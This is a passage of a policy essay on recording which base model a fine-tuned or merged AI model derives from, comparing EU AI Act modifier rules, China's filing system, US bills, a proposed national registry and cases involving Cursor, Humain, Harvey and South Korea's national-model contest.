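Most modifiers never become providers, and the guidelines don't specify who is responsible for their changes. Orrick thinks the responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider, unless the modifier markets the model under their own name. The firm also notes that the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, and suggests that providers write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts.

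That could work between A and a company that pays for a licence, but it won't work for C, who downloaded a free model and has no contract beyond the licence. If A added reporting duties to that licence, the model might no longer count as free and open-source under the Act, and A could lose its exemptions.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also order a recall. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

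In the running example, these powers apply to A. They probably don't apply to B, whose share of the compute is tiny, or to C, who only averaged weights, or to E, who only rounded them. The Commission could tell A to withdraw its checkpoint, but the product would still produce insecure code.

E might still have duties for its product, because the Act has separate rules for AI systems. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that modifying a high-risk system can also make someone its provider, and that test doesn't depend on compute. But if E's product were a safety component of a medical device, for instance, the high-risk rules would apply only from August 2028, because of the delay that Mayer Brown describes.

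### China's filings

China comes closer to making companies name the model they build on. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion has had to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. An app that only calls a model already on file goes through a lighter procedure, called registration, with the local branch.

The agency counted 302 services filed by the end of 2024 and 105 apps registered that year. In the same announcement, it required apps already online to display the name and filing number of the model they use. A 2024 technical standard for these services also required companies that build on someone else's foundation model to choose a filed one.

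If E sold its product to the public in China by calling a filed model, customers could therefore look up which model it used. But the filing number identifies a service rather than a set of weights, so it wouldn't distinguish A's March file from the April one. The system also doesn't cover C, who uploads a merge but doesn't run a service.

### The American bills and a national registry

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major AI bills that were before Congress in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

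The comparison of the bills mentions no duty to record a base model. The bills focus on companies that develop the most advanced models, which leaves out nearly everyone who fine-tunes one. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act scaled its requirements, including model cards, to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

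The SAFE AI Act would nevertheless raise the question of lineage, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If B's fine-tune of A's model caused the harm, a court would have to decide whose model it was, and would want to know which checkpoint B started from and what B changed.

A government could also keep the record itself. Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed this in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). Developers of the largest models would give the government basic information about those models in confidence. They mainly argue that a government can't sensibly regulate an industry it can't see, and that registration requires much less of companies than a licence does.

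Other writers distrust any system that starts with governments tracking models. Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing and surveillance of models would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, and that the law should regulate what people do with models instead. A registry could become a licensing system if the government later refused entries.

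The proposal has a more basic limit for tracing faults. A registry of the largest models would include A's model if it is big enough, but not the fine-tune, the merge or the product. If the registry were confidential, E also couldn't use it to look up what C's merge came from.

### Cursor, Humain and Harvey

Companies have few legal duties here, so they largely decide for themselves whether and when to name a base model. In March 2026, the US company behind the Cursor code editor launched a coding model called Composer 2, and its announcement didn't mention any other company's model. A user soon noticed the name of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in an identifier the service used. Cursor then confirmed that Composer 2 had started from Kimi, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot said that Cursor had access through an authorized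 commercial partnership, so the complaint was about disclosure rather than permission.

Cursor's technical report, also from March, names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes two stages of further training, first mainly on code and then by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in August that Composer 2.5, released in May, still used the same base. The technical report contains everything the parent field would, but someone who had read only the launch announcement would have taken Composer 2 for an original model.

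This is also one of the few cases in which a company gave a figure for compute. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times as much compute as the base, or nine times the EU threshold. If Cursor measured compute the way the Commission does, and if a coding model is general enough to fall under the rules, Cursor would be a provider in the EU with its own documentation duties.

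Humain, a Saudi company backed by the state's investment fund, named its base model when it announced its Arabic model humain-m3 on 3 September 2026. It described humain-m3 as a version of MiniMax-M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax (Liu, 2026, *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*). The name humain-m3 also refers to the base model. Humain published the model's size, 428 billion weights, and the amount of further training, over a trillion tokens.

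Those numbers are nearly enough to apply the EU test. Humain would exceed the one-third threshold only if MiniMax had trained the original model on fewer than about three trillion tokens. That is unlikely for a large model in 2026, since the Commission's examples include much smaller models trained on 18 and 36 trillion tokens. So Humain, which was open about its base, probably has no duties as a modifier. Cursor probably does, but it wasn't open about its base at first.

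The result for Humain could change if it couldn't estimate MiniMax's compute. The fallback threshold would then be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, unless MiniMax-M3 counts as a systemic-risk model. Training on a trillion tokens exceeds that threshold if the model uses more than about 5.6 billion of its weights for each token, and a model this size very likely does.

Xinhua's other examples show that companies can rely on the same family of models in different ways. The legal AI company Harvey trained its model Tenet from Kimi K3 for about two months, and Tenet fully completes nearly twice as many of Harvey's general legal tasks as Kimi K3 does. Thinking Machines Lab followed the design of DeepSeek V3 for its Inkling model and used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data, but it didn't start from Chinese weights. A record of weights would link Tenet to Kimi K3 but list no parent for Inkling.

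### South Korea's contest for a national model

In August 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to compete to build "independent" AI models, with state support and eliminations along the way. Whether a team stayed in the competition depended on what its model was derived from.

On 1 January 2026, the head of a Korean start-up, Sionic AI, accused one of the teams, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The evidence was a very high cosine similarity between some of the small vectors of scaling factors in the two models' layers. These factors are usually positive and similar in size, so unrelated models can also score highly. For instance, the vectors (1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0) don't rise and fall together, but their cosine similarity is 0.993.

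Upstage responded the next day by showing its training logs and early checkpoints at a public session, and the accuser later apologized. The dated checkpoints, which were missing in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, settled this dispute within days.

Another team, Naver Cloud, had used the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen in its model. The encoder turns images into numbers that the language model can process. Naver argued that the encoder was a standard, replaceable part and that it had built the core of the model itself. The ministry decided that the model didn't meet its standard of independence, and Naver dropped out of the contest in January.

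The disagreement over Naver's model was about how much of an "independent" model may consist of borrowed weights, which the rules hadn't made clear enough to the teams in advance. Nobody disputed where the model's encoder came from. A parent field would also have been unclear, because a single entry for the whole model can't show that only one part came from Qwen.

### Developers, modifiers or platforms

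People who want to put the duties on original developers point out that these developers are few and have the staff and money to test their models. The original developers also make the one decision nobody can reverse, to release the weights. Before doing so, A could test how easily fine-tuning removes its own safeguards. But A can't anticipate everything others will do. The Commission accepts this for very large modifications, where it considers that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk.

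The best argument for duties on modifiers is that only B knows what B did. If the law covered only A, anyone could undo A's precautions with a cheap fine-tune without having to explain it to anyone. But there are a lot of modifiers, many of them hobbyists, and requiring a full risk assessment for every derived model would end most of the hobbyists' work. Naming the parent's exact file and responding to a recall notice take only minutes, so a duty limited to those two things seems reasonable even for C.

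Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face could refuse uploads with a blank parent field, keep a model's entry after its owner deletes it, and send A's warning to the owner of every recorded descendant, none of which A or B can do. EU law doesn't require this of them as model providers, because the guidelines treat the uploader as the provider, not the host. A platform can't tell whether an uploader who enters "none" as the parent is right, and the error rates of fingerprint tests are a good reason not to block uploads automatically based on them. Platforms could still preserve and pass on what uploaders declare without judging who is right.

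None of the three covers E, since it didn't train or upload anything. To cover E, the duty would have to require whoever sells a product to keep the hash of the model inside it and to name that model when a customer or regulator asks. China's display rule for apps is a rough version of this, without the hash.
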